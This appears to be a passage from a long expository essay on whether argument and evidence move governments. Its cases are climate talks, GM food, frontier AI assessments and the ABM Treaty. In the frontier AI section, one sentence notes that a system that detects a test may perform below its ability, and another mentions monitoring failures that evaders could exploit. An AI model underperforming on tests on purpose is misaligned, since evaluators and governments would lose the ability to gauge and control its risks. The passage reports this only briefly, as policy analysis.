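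Hundreds of scientists review published work for the IPCC, which does no research of its own, and write a report of perhaps two thousand pages with a short summary for policymakers. Governments send written comments on the drafts. Any of the 195 member governments can then send delegates to meet the lead authors, usually for about a week, to go through the summary line by line and reach consensus on every sentence. Delegates can ask for clearer wording, a different emphasis or a deletion, but the authors can refuse anything that contradicts the full report.

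This is an unusually pure form of arguing, because a delegate who dislikes a sentence has to say what is wrong with it in front of the people who know the evidence. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a finding that humans were affecting the climate. Delegates and authors considered many adjectives before settling on a "discernible" human influence. In 2021, after 26 more years of evidence, governments approved the statement that human influence on warming was "unequivocal".

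Governments sometimes disown findings they have approved line by line, although that approval should also make this harder. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. They had accepted the summary as a fair account of the science but could still object to any suggestion that they had to act on it.

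The need for consensus weakens a summary most where the findings bear on who should pay. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the summary's section on that subject. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

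Ulbert and colleagues also noticed that the IPCC's authority depends on appearing politically neutral, so its scientists must avoid many of the questions that governments dispute. Grundmann goes further and argues that the pursuit of consensus was counterproductive. On ozone, American diplomats, scientists and campaigners had gone abroad to make the case for controls. On climate, he suggests, Europeans may have relied on the IPCC to persuade Americans and made little effort to influence American opinion themselves.

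### How 1.5°C entered the Paris Agreement

In 2010, governments adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C. Small island states feared that 2°C would put much of their land under water, so governments also promised to review by 2015 whether the limit should be 1.5°C.

Governments set up the Structured Expert Dialogue for the review. Between June 2013 and February 2015, more than 70 experts presented evidence to delegates, who had no text to negotiate and could question them directly. The two facilitators, a Swiss ecologist and a Chinese economist, published their conclusions in May 2015. They rejected the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" below which the world was safe, and called it a "defence line" that governments should push as low as possible. They also admitted that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

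The dialogue weakened the case against the islands. Experts had told all the delegations together that serious harm would begin below 2°C, so a delegate could no longer easily say that science had set 2°C as the limit. But evidence of harm does not establish a particular limit, since 1.4°C would be safer still than 1.5°C. Governments asked the IPCC to study 1.5°C only after putting it in the treaty, so the most thorough evidence came three years after the commitment.

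The island states had been demanding a 1.5°C limit since before the 2009 conference in Copenhagen, and their case was partly moral. By the Paris conference in December 2015, they had more allies. More than a hundred countries supported the 1.5°C limit, and Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had assembled a "high ambition coalition" that came to include the European Union, the United States and Brazil. A government that opposed 1.5°C in the final days risked isolation, and this pressure was a form of social influence. Saudi Arabia, which had resisted drawing conclusions from the expert dialogue, eventually accepted the text.

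States also traded concessions. The islands got an article on the losses that climate change causes, and the United States got a sentence stating that the article gave no basis for liability or compensation. Richer countries had a goal of raising $100 billion a year for poorer ones, and they agreed to extend it to 2025.

The wording also made 1.5°C easy to accept. Governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. Their pledges at the time pointed to around 3°C, and no government had to change its own pledge for the treaty to include the lower goal. The evidence probably explains why opponents found that goal hard to attack, but the coalition better explains why the treaty includes it.

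Informal preparation of this kind may help weaker parties in general. In a master's dissertation on campaign groups in environmental talks, *In Search of Reasoned Consensus*, Nikolic (2014) found that the groups' arguments gained credibility in formal negotiations when the groups had already engaged successfully outside them. The islands similarly spent six years making their case before it reached the final text.

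### Who should cut how much

Climate talks at The Hague collapsed in November 2000 even though the main opponents agreed on the science. According to Grundmann, the European Union and the United States both accepted that humans were warming the planet and that countries had to act. They disagreed about how far a country could meet its target by buying emission cuts abroad or planting forests. Frank Loy, who led the American delegation, said that "nations can only negotiate abroad what they believe they can ratify at home".

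Jens Steffek, who studied the climate talks for Ulbert and colleagues, traced the recurring deadlock to a deeper disagreement about fair shares. In the 1992 climate convention, governments accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that everyone should act but rich countries should do more. They never agreed on how to measure the difference, and how much each country should do depends largely on the measure chosen. These are approximate figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement.

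| Measure | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all emissions since 1850 | 24% | 15% | 3% |
| Share of emissions in 2024 | 13% | 32% | 8% |
| Tonnes per person in 2024 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

The United States bears the most responsibility if fairness depends on past emissions, and China does if it depends on present ones. India's claim to emit more looks strong when emissions are counted per person. All these figures are sound, so better measurement cannot settle which one to use. In 1997, Brazil proposed dividing the cuts among rich countries according to their past contribution to warming. That July, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would exempt developing countries from new commitments in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December, required cuts only from industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it.

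The deadlock Steffek describes is weaker evidence than it looks for the view of Ulbert and colleagues that arguing matters for dividing costs as well as for writing rules. Governments with opposed interests tend to favour opposed principles, so the conflict over money may have caused the quarrel over fairness, rather than the reverse.

The Paris Agreement also casts doubt on the idea that states must first agree on what is fair. In Paris, governments gave up seeking that agreement. Instead, each sets its own pledge and explains why it considers the pledge fair. Nearly every country joined the treaty, but the pledges add up to much less than its goal requires, and there is no agreed standard for judging whether a particular country has promised too little.

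Argument has still had some influence on who pays. In 2022, after resisting for three decades, rich countries agreed to a fund for climate damage in vulnerable countries, but by late 2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion to it. In 2024, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance, and rich countries agreed only to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. Poorer countries have won acceptance for the principle that they should get help, as they did on ozone, but have had much less influence on the amount. The ozone fund was easier to agree on partly because the sums were so small.

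### Talking without negotiating

The Talanoa Dialogue of 2018 was meant to let governments exchange reasons without the pressure of a negotiation. Fiji, which presided over the climate talks that year, named it after a Pacific tradition of discussing problems through stories. Participants were to answer three questions without blaming one another: where are we, where do we want to go, and how do we get there? In Bonn that May, around 300 people from governments, companies, cities and campaign groups sat in small circles and told several hundred stories. Ministers continued the discussions in Katowice in December.

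Governments had set up the dialogue to inform the new pledges due by 2020, and there is little sign that it did. By the end of 2020, 75 parties, responsible for about 30% of world emissions, had submitted new or updated pledges. The UN's climate office calculated that these pledges would bring the parties' combined emissions in 2030 to less than 1% below the 2010 level. The IPCC's path to 1.5°C involved a global cut of about 45% over the same period. The United States and Japan announced much larger cuts in 2021, but the American change followed an election, and Japan's followed a new prime minister's decision and American encouragement.

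The dialogue may have improved trust, which is hard to measure, but it required little of participants. A minister could tell a moving story about a flooded village and keep the same energy policy, because nobody had the task of asking how the policy fitted with the story.

Every five years, governments conduct a global stocktake of their collective progress towards the goals of the Paris Agreement, and they are supposed to use the result in their next pledges. For the first one, experts and delegates held three rounds of technical discussions in 2022 and 2023. Governments then negotiated a political conclusion in Dubai in December 2023. They recognised that a path to 1.5°C required cutting emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. For the first time at a climate conference, they also called for a transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. During the conference,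 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had written to its members urging them to reject any such wording.

Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 pledges. In November 2025, the UN climate office estimated that the pledges made by then would reduce emissions by about 12% from 2019 to 2035, a fifth of the cut that governments had recognised as necessary. China promised an absolute cut of 7% to 10% from its peak emissions, having previously promised only to slow and then stop their growth. Cheap Chinese solar panels and batteries probably explain more of that promise than what delegates said in Dubai. Most governments that submitted early said the stocktake had informed their plans, but they had already agreed to explain how it did, so their statements are weak evidence that it persuaded them.

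The Paris Agreement's global stocktake assesses only collective progress because many governments refused to have countries assessed individually. A government can therefore agree that the world is doing too little while still maintaining that its own share is fair.

### Belém and after

At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, more than 80 countries wanted a roadmap for the transition away from fossil fuels that everyone had called for in Dubai. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other producers opposed it, and the final decision did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil said it would draw up a voluntary roadmap outside the formal talks, and Colombia and the Netherlands announced a separate conference for willing countries in April 2026, much as Canada had done for landmines. Supporters could quote what the producers had agreed to in Dubai, but the consensus rule let the producers block the text without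 winning the argument.

Governments agreed in Belém to call for tripling, by 2035, the money that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change. Türkiye and Australia had both wanted to host the 2026 conference, and they settled the dispute with a trade in which Türkiye got the venue, in Antalya, and Australia got to lead the negotiations.

Governments disagree even about the schedule for the science. Many European and island governments want the IPCC's next reports finished in time to inform the second stocktake, in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia and others have objected that this timetable is too short for scientists and officials in developing countries to participate fully. The objection has merit, but a later date would also let governments write their pledges without facing some inconvenient evidence. In October 2025, governments again failed to agree on a timetable.

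The United States sent no official delegation to the 2025 UN climate summit in Belém. In January 2026, it left the Paris Agreement for the second time and announced that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC. American delegates had helped to approve every IPCC summary since 1990, so other governments could quote wording that the United States had accepted. If it stays away from the next approval session, they will not be able to do that with the new summary.

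## Does scientific uncertainty make governments more open to argument?

Scientific uncertainty could make a government more open to argument or give it grounds for delay. A government that doesn't know how dangerous something is, or what it stands to lose, has less reason to defend a fixed position and may listen more carefully. Ulbert and colleagues drew on psychological research which found that people accept arguments against their existing views more readily when they are very unsure or feel threatened. But uncertainty also gives a government a respectable reason to wait, because it can say that nobody should pay for a remedy until scientists have shown that there is a problem.

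Waiting for more evidence is sometimes the right choice. In an example with invented numbers, Belmar thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system is hazardous. If it is, it will do 40 units of harm unless Belmar adopts a safety rule, which imposes a burden of 10 units. The average loss is 12 units if Belmar ignores the danger and 10 if it adopts the rule at once. Suppose a year of research would show whether the system is hazardous. If only 4 of the 40 units of harm would occur in that year, waiting lowers the average loss to 4.2, because Belmar will probably find that it never needs the rule. If 30 would occur in that year, the average loss from waiting is 12, which is worse than adopting the rule at once. A delegate who wants Belmar to act now therefore has to show that the harm would come soon or be hard to reverse. In the ozone negotiations, the long life of CFCs in the atmosphere helped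 supporters of controls make that case.

Ulbert and colleagues expected uncertain governments to be more open to persuasion, but found that uncertainty was neither necessary nor sufficient. Arguments also moved governments that had been fairly certain. Armies, for example, were confident that landmines were useful until the Red Cross study gave them reason to doubt it. Uncertain governments, meanwhile, could commission studies instead of making a decision. Uncertainty did create openings for knowledge brokers, but how the talks were organised determined which of them gained access.

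This finding comes from only a few cases, and "uncertainty" covers both uncertainty about the science and uncertainty about a government's own interests, which don't always occur together. Saudi Arabia, for example, can be unsure how fast the ice sheets will melt and still know that it has an interest in selling oil.

### Not knowing where disaster begins

It also matters whether people are unsure how bad a disaster would be or how far they can go before they cause one. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested both kinds of doubt in a game about dangerous climate change. Doubt about the size of the loss made little difference to whether groups cooperated, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure of the threshold, the point at which disaster strikes.

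Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of doubt at which this happens. They put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 they could lose but not spend. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every player lost €15.

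Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. A group could reach 100 with cheap chips alone, so it needed 50 expensive ones. If the players split the cost equally, each spent €6 and went home with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody bought any chips.

A selfish player in such a group has good reason to contribute when the others do. If she bought no chips, she would save €5.25, after allowing for their small return, but would cause the disaster and lose €15. She would make the same choice if she knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, since even the smallest loss is greater than the saving. Doubt about the size of the harm therefore need not prevent cooperation.

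Uncertainty about the threshold weakens each player's incentive to buy chips because any single chip is unlikely to be decisive. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also receives the 5 cents that every chip pays each player. She gets back 20 cents for a chip that costs €1, even though the ten players together gain €2 from it. Buying an expensive chip pays off for her only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips.

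The results changed sharply at about that point. There were ten groups in each version of the game.

| Where players knew the threshold lay | Buyer's average return on one more €1 chip | Groups that made certain of avoiding disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
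| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the last three rows, only one of the thirty groups reduced its risk at all, by 7%.

Before buying their chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, and everyone saw the numbers. In a questionnaire afterwards, most players facing a small range said they had proposed what was best for the group and pledged what they meant to give, while most players facing a large range said they had chosen both numbers to get the others to contribute more. With a large range, the others therefore had as little reason to believe these numbers as Arden had to believe the warning from Belmar's delegate.

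However, the players could only exchange numbers. They couldn't explain their proposals or challenge anyone else's, so the experiment shows that promises fail under this kind of doubt but provides less evidence about whether reasons would. If players had been able to argue, one might have persuaded the others to care about the group's €2 as well as their own 20 cents, but that would have required the ambitious kind of persuasion, which changes what people want.

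The game also held uncertainty fixed and let players act only once, whereas governments meet repeatedly and learn as they go. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore used a ten-round game in which better information could arrive halfway through. In Australia, 240 people played in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money.

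Groups that knew the threshold was $120 contributed $119 on average, and nine out of ten reached it. Other groups knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and three out of ten reached $120. Some groups started with the same wide range but received an unexpected warning before the sixth round. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 hardly helped, with four out of ten groups reaching $120, but seven out of ten reached it when the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132.

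With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance, although the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Contributions peaked in the round after the warning and then declined. Only two of these ten groups reached $132 ($22 a player), the total needed to be completely safe. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that groups cooperate more with a vague threshold than with none at all, so telling governments about a danger that nobody can locate may still be worthwhile.

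All these players knew the odds, because the experimenters told them that every value in the range was equally likely. In a related experiment, groups had particular trouble when they did not know even the odds, although it helped when members showed early on that they were willing to share the burden.

### What negotiators do with a forecast

Students and university staff may not reason like diplomats, who have instructions from home and years of experience. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference. More than half were active negotiators, and eight of them led their delegations.

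The researchers first asked each person how likely the world was to warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or more than 4°C by 2100, given the pledges governments had made. The median answer for less than 2°C was 8%. Many people who were about to agree on a limit "well below" 2°C evidently didn't believe the world would meet it.

Each person then saw what climate models predicted if global emissions stayed roughly constant for the rest of the century, and gave new estimates for that case. About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly. Another 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. Most of those who moved did not move far. On Bosetti and colleagues' measure, the average distance between each person's answers and the forecast fell only from 0.41 to 0.32.

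More than a hundred European business students, who had prepared for months to play delegates in a mock climate negotiation, answered the same questions. They began with beliefs similar to the real negotiators' but ended closer to the forecast. Other policymakers at the conference also ended closer to it than the negotiators did.

There are several possible reasons for this. The policymakers were more confident in their first estimates than the students, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale compared with 4. Negotiators may also have hesitated to give a stranger an estimate that conflicted with their country's position. Some may have answered a different question by allowing for the chance that emissions would not follow the path they had been told to assume. Part of the caution may have been sound judgment, since an expert who knows the models' weaknesses could reasonably give them less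 weight. The figures are also rough, because only 18% of the policymakers gave first estimates that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest.

The way the researchers presented the forecast affected how policymakers responded. Some saw only the average and the range that covered 90% of the predictions. Others also saw a dot for each of the 30 models, which showed where the predictions clustered and which ones were unusual. Those who saw the dots were more likely to move towards the forecast, except on the chance of warming above 4°C. The students responded in much the same way to every version, so testing a chart on students may be a poor guide to how ministers will respond to it.

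Bosetti and colleagues measured what people believed within a single interview, and nobody had to defend a new belief to their government. The experiment therefore doesn't show that changing a negotiator's estimate would change what the country will accept. It does suggest that experts who want to influence negotiators should show how individual studies differ, even if this makes the evidence seem weaker.

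### Experts and genetically modified food

The United States and the European Union spent years trying to agree through argument on common rules for genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered, for example to resist insects or weedkillers. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. Many European consumers distrusted them, and the EU approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004.

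In May 2000, the US and the EU set up a forum of people from outside government. It was to include scientists, ethicists, farmers, environmentalists and consumers, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Cooperation on Biotechnology* (2000). Within seven months, the forum produced a report with 23 recommendations, according to an announcement by the US government's International Information Programs service. These ranged from mandatory safety examinations to the role of precaution. The forum said both sides should at the very least require labels on products containing new genetic material, according to BioCentury's *EU/US panel recommends mandatory biotech labels* (2000).

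So a varied group of experts could agree quickly on a difficult subject, but their agreement did not bind either government. The EU tightened its labelling rules in 2003. The United States had no national labelling requirement until 2016, when Congress passed a law after Vermont had adopted its own. In 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where they could win a ruling and threaten trade penalties.

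In the main study of the dispute, the political scientist Mark Pollack and the lawyer Gregory Shaffer (2009) argue that GM rules had become so political and so entrenched on both sides that there was little room for deliberation. They argue that each side had reason to bargain hard and to look for the international body most likely to favour it. In a 2010 post on the law blog Opinio Juris, *The Interaction of International and Domestic Law*, they call deliberation "a hothouse flower that flourishes only under restrictive conditions."

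They think interest groups made use of existing differences between Europe and America, helped by chance events such as the European food-safety scandals of the 1990s, and that different attitudes to food or risk did not make disagreement inevitable. Once the two systems had grown apart, companies, farmers and regulators adapted to them, and change became costly. Each side then tried to make the other bear that cost by getting its own standards adopted internationally. Even the Codex Alimentarius, a body that sets voluntary food standards and had worked mainly through technical discussion, became a place for political fights.

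Trade also influenced talks that were supposed to be about evidence. In a review of the book *When Cooperation Fails*, Cho (2010) notes that a transatlantic group of officials working on biotechnology aimed to reduce unnecessary trade barriers. European officials had reason to suspect that any agreement in such a group would increase American exports.

The dispute eventually changed both sides' behavior. The WTO judges required governments to follow certain procedures but did not specify how strict GM rules should be. According to Opinio Juris, the ruling strengthened the European Commission, which wanted to resume approvals. American regulators began to require more trials before companies could sell many GM seeds, and American farmers avoided some new crops that they feared Europe would reject. Legal pressure and the fear of lost sales probably explain these changes better than persuasion,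 and the two systems remained very different.

It is hard to know whether the forum failed because positions had hardened or because it had no formal role in the decision. It started four years after the first large plantings, and neither government had promised to answer its recommendations. An earlier forum, or one whose advice governments had to answer in public, might have achieved more. In this case, uncertainty about long-term effects was not enough to make either government open to argument. Seed companies and organic farmers knew which rules they wanted even while scientists could still disagree about those effects.

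### What experts agree on about frontier AI

Governments discussing frontier AI now have two international scientific assessments. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched a preliminary report at the end of June. The panel's main warning, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

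The February report gives a more detailed picture of where experts agree and where they don't.

| Subject | Broadly agreed in February 2026 | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Criminals already use general-purpose AI | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
| Biological weapons | Some developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a model would help a beginner | How much the real danger rises, given the practical obstacles |
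| Safeguards | No combination of methods prevents every failure | How well a test predicts behaviour in real use |
| Loss of control | Systems lacked the abilities it would take, but were improving in relevant ones | How likely it is, and how soon it could happen |
| Pace of progress | Abilities had grown quickly, especially in mathematics and programming | Whether progress will slow, continue or speed up by 2030 |

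Much of the agreement is about what has already happened, while the dispute is largely about what comes next. Most of the disputed questions are ones whose answers could justify strict limits. A government can therefore accept everything in the middle column and still say that the case for a cap on training is unproven.

The experts describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt rules that prove useless or harmful. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent serious damage. Belmar faces the same choice in deciding whether to wait for a year of research, but here nobody knows how much harm would occur in that year or whether the research would settle anything.

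### How the two bodies work

The two assessments differ in who chooses the experts and who can correct them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on the drafts, but the writers decide what the report says.

The UN panel has 40 members, who come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. According to ITU, the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, although the United States voted against. Under the panel's rules, at most two members can share a nationality, and its reports should inform policy without prescribing it. The panel presented its findings to governments on 6 July at the opening of the first UN dialogue on AI governance, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue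 on AI Governance*.

Unlike the climate panel, neither body asks governments to approve its text line by line. Skipping this step saves time and prevents a government from deleting findings it dislikes, but it also means governments have endorsed less. If Belmar's delegate quotes the UN panel's warning about safeguards, Arden's delegate can reply that Arden never endorsed it.

The UN panel probably has the better claim to speak for countries that do not build frontier systems, because the General Assembly gave each of them a vote on its members. The safety report has had more time to build a detailed account of the evidence. A government that distrusts one may accept the other, but it should not count their agreement as two independent opinions, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and both bodies depend on much of the same published research.

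Governments also depend on companies for information. Developers know far more about their own systems than outsiders do, and they decide much of what outsiders can see. Ozone scientists could take measurements from a balloon without DuPont's permission, but a scientist who wants to know how a company monitors its most capable model usually needs the company's help.

### Agreeing for different reasons

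Two governments can accept the same conclusion for different reasons, and those reasons determine how long their agreement will last. Suppose two hypothetical states, Arden and Belmar, both declare that the risk from today's systems is low. Arden trusts its safeguards, while Belmar thinks the systems are too weak to do much damage. When a more capable system arrives, Arden sees no reason to change its policy, but Belmar thinks it has lost its only reason for reassurance. A joint statement that gave only the conclusion would have hidden this disagreement until it became urgent.

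Secrecy would make it harder to find out whose reasons are better. Suppose a company in Arden shows an outside reviewer cases in which its monitoring failed, but leaves them out of its public report. The omission may be justified, since the details would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. But Belmar's officials cannot see the evidence, so they have to trust both the company and the reviewer. If the reviewer also comes from Arden, even a critical review may not reassure them.

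### Which kind of uncertainty AI resembles

Frontier AI looks most like the version of the threshold game in which players know neither where the danger begins nor the odds. Experts are also unsure how bad a disaster would be, but the experiments suggest this is less of an obstacle to cooperation. Two governments could disagree about whether an uncontrolled system would cause a thousand deaths or a million and still both want to avoid it. They will find it much harder to cooperate if neither knows whether the next system, or one ten times as capable, would cross the threshold.

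No measure of AI indicates danger as clearly as the chlorine level did for the ozone hole. The computing used to train a system is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. Tests of specific abilities measure danger more directly, though a system that detects a test may perform below its ability.

In some ways, the game is easier than the real problem. If one player contributed too little, the others could make up the difference, but one careless frontier AI developer might cause a disaster however cautious the rest are. The game also didn't reward players for getting ahead of the others, whereas a state that gets ahead in AI may gain money and military strength.

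Better science may therefore have little effect on governments at first and a large effect later. In both experiments, moderately reducing uncertainty did almost nothing, and cooperation improved only when the range of possible thresholds became very narrow. Barrett and Dannenberg's remedy for a threshold that stays vague is a form of bargaining. They conclude that countries would then need some way to enforce cooperation, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

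Some AI dangers, however, have no hidden threshold. Cyberattacks and faulty medical advice cause harm case by case, and each case leaves evidence that governments can examine. A delegate can argue for incident reports by pointing to accidents that have already happened, as Arden's did with the hospital. Arguing for a cap on training, by contrast, means defending a particular number, and the other side can always ask why it should not be higher.

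## Can argument move military rivals?

Military rivals have good reason to distrust each other's arguments, because each would gain if the other gave up a weapon. In June 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American case for limiting defences against nuclear missiles. Five years later, his government signed a treaty that allowed each side only two small defensive sites. If American arguments led to the treaty, argument has worked in one of the hardest settings. To judge whether they did, we have to ask what changed, when, and what else had changed by then. The same questions apply to later talks on nuclear tests, biological weapons and a ban on nuclear weapons.

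### Why a defence might be dangerous

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are interceptors meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s, some American scientists came to believe that ABMs would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani separates their argument into a claim about the arms race and a claim about crises.

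Some invented numbers illustrate both claims. Suppose Arden and Belmar each have 1,000 warheads, and Arden builds a defence that can stop 200. Belmar can cancel it out by building 200 more warheads. If a warhead is cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop it, Arden has spent more than Belmar and is no safer. Now suppose a crisis begins before Belmar has built the extra warheads. If Arden strikes first and destroys 800 of Belmar's warheads on the ground, its defence can stop the remaining 200. But 800 will get through if Arden waits and Belmar fires all 1,000. When both states have such defences, each has a reason to attack before the other does.

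This argument suits rivals because it appeals to each side's own safety. But the Soviet Union had reason to distrust it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002), the Soviets had begun building defences around Moscow in 1962 or 1963, with 128 interceptors planned. The United States had not yet deployed any interceptors, but it had many more long-range missiles. A Soviet general could reasonably think that the Americans wanted to stop the race in missile defence, where they were behind, and keep their lead in long-range missiles.

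President Lyndon Johnson brought his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to meet Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey. Benjamin Read, a State Department official, summarised the exchanges in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*. Kosygin said that offensive weapons were the real source of tension and that he would discuss defences only together with them. McNamara answered that he had meant to discuss both. Kosygin also said he was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. This comparison was central to the American argument, but Kosygin took it as a sign of a "commercial approach" to the problem. Two days later, he said that talks could achieve little while the Vietnam War continued.

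The setting probably made things worse. In a letter of 4 August 1967, now in the National Security Archive's collection, the American ambassador in Moscow described a conversation with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara present his case over lunch in front of so many people, since McNamara had been much more convincing in private. Lunch had also ended before McNamara finished. Dobrynin mentioned a long debate inside the Soviet government and complained that opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that no diplomat could answer.

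### The scientists' case

Soviet scientists could answer technical points, and some had been discussing missile defence with Americans for years. The Pugwash conferences, an unofficial dialogue that began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In January 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defences at a Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India.

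The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that such meetings influenced Soviet policy. On his account, American scientists convinced leading Soviet scientists, who then took the argument to the Soviet leadership. Rani checks the evidence for each step, and it is good for the first. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was apparently very sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind.

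The second step is harder to establish. The scientists had access to Soviet leaders, and officials from Moscow attended a meeting of a Soviet-American study group on disarmament in December 1967. But there is little record of what the scientists told the leadership. Soviet diplomats later used the American argument, perhaps because they believed it or perhaps only because they thought Americans would respond to it.

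In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) also traces the treaty to experts but puts more weight on American politics. He describes an epistemic community, like the one Haas saw behind the ozone treaty, that formed inside the United States. Its members first won over their own government, which then based its negotiations with Moscow on their theory. A note in the article lists other Soviet motives, including fear of American technology, a wish to be recognised as an equal, and the hope of saving money.

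| When | What people argued | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | American scientists made their case at Udaipur | The Soviet Union was building its Moscow system and was far behind in long-range missiles |
| June 1967 | Kosygin rejected McNamara's case | The Soviet missile force was growing fast |
| 1968 | Unofficial meetings continued | Work on the Moscow system slowed |
| November 1969 | The chief Soviet negotiator said that missile defences were destabilising | The Soviet Union was close to equality in missile numbers; the US Senate had approved an American system by one vote |
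| 1970 | Moscow accepted an American proposal to defend only the two capitals | American intelligence analysts reported that Moscow had reduced its plans |
| May 1971 | The two governments announced a way forward | They agreed to link a treaty on defences to limits on offensive missiles |

### The case for parity, cost and trade

The growth of the Soviet missile force explains the timing well. In 1967, the Soviet Union was still far behind the United States, and a government in that position has little reason to accept a freeze. By 1970, it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that Soviet leaders wanted to turn this new strength into prestige, and that President Richard Nixon needed a diplomatic success while the Vietnam War dragged on.

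The two sides also made a trade. Moscow worried most about American missile defences, and Washington about the growing number of Soviet missiles. The 1972 treaty limited defences permanently, while a separate five-year agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reports that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had wanted an American defensive system partly as a bargaining chip.

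The documents Burr collected also complicate the idea that the United States persuaded the Soviet Union, because the White House itself did not fully accept the argument. In May 1969, Kissinger told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", since it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. In April 1970, American negotiators proposed that each side defend only its capital. Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them get money from Congress for a larger system. When the Soviet delegation showed interest, the American defence secretary worried that the news would leak and make Congress less likely to fund the larger system.

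Nixon had little chance of getting the larger system anyway. Scientists had testified against it in Congress, where it was also unpopular because of its cost and technical problems. The American arguments against missile defence may therefore have had their clearest effect in Washington, where they limited what Nixon could build and so what he could trade away in negotiations.

Rani considers two explanations of the Soviet decision about equally likely. Soviet leaders may still have hoped to build a good defence, in which case the scientists' warning was probably crucial, or they may have already concluded that it would not work, in which case they gave up very little by signing. In August 1970, CIA analysts favoured the second explanation. They thought Moscow had cut back its system because an attacker could overwhelm it or exhaust its interceptors. A later Soviet document, translated in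 *Very modest expectations* (2012), gives some support to this pessimism. According to the document, the improved Moscow system could stop one ballistic missile from some directions, or up to six shorter-range missiles fired from West Germany.

These two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Half of McNamara's argument was that an attacker can cheaply overwhelm a defence. A Soviet leader who accepted this had changed his beliefs about the facts, whether he learned it from an American physicist or from his own engineers. This was the modest kind of persuasion, since he had wanted a secure Soviet Union all along. There is much less evidence that Soviet leaders accepted the other half, about the temptation to strike first in a crisis.

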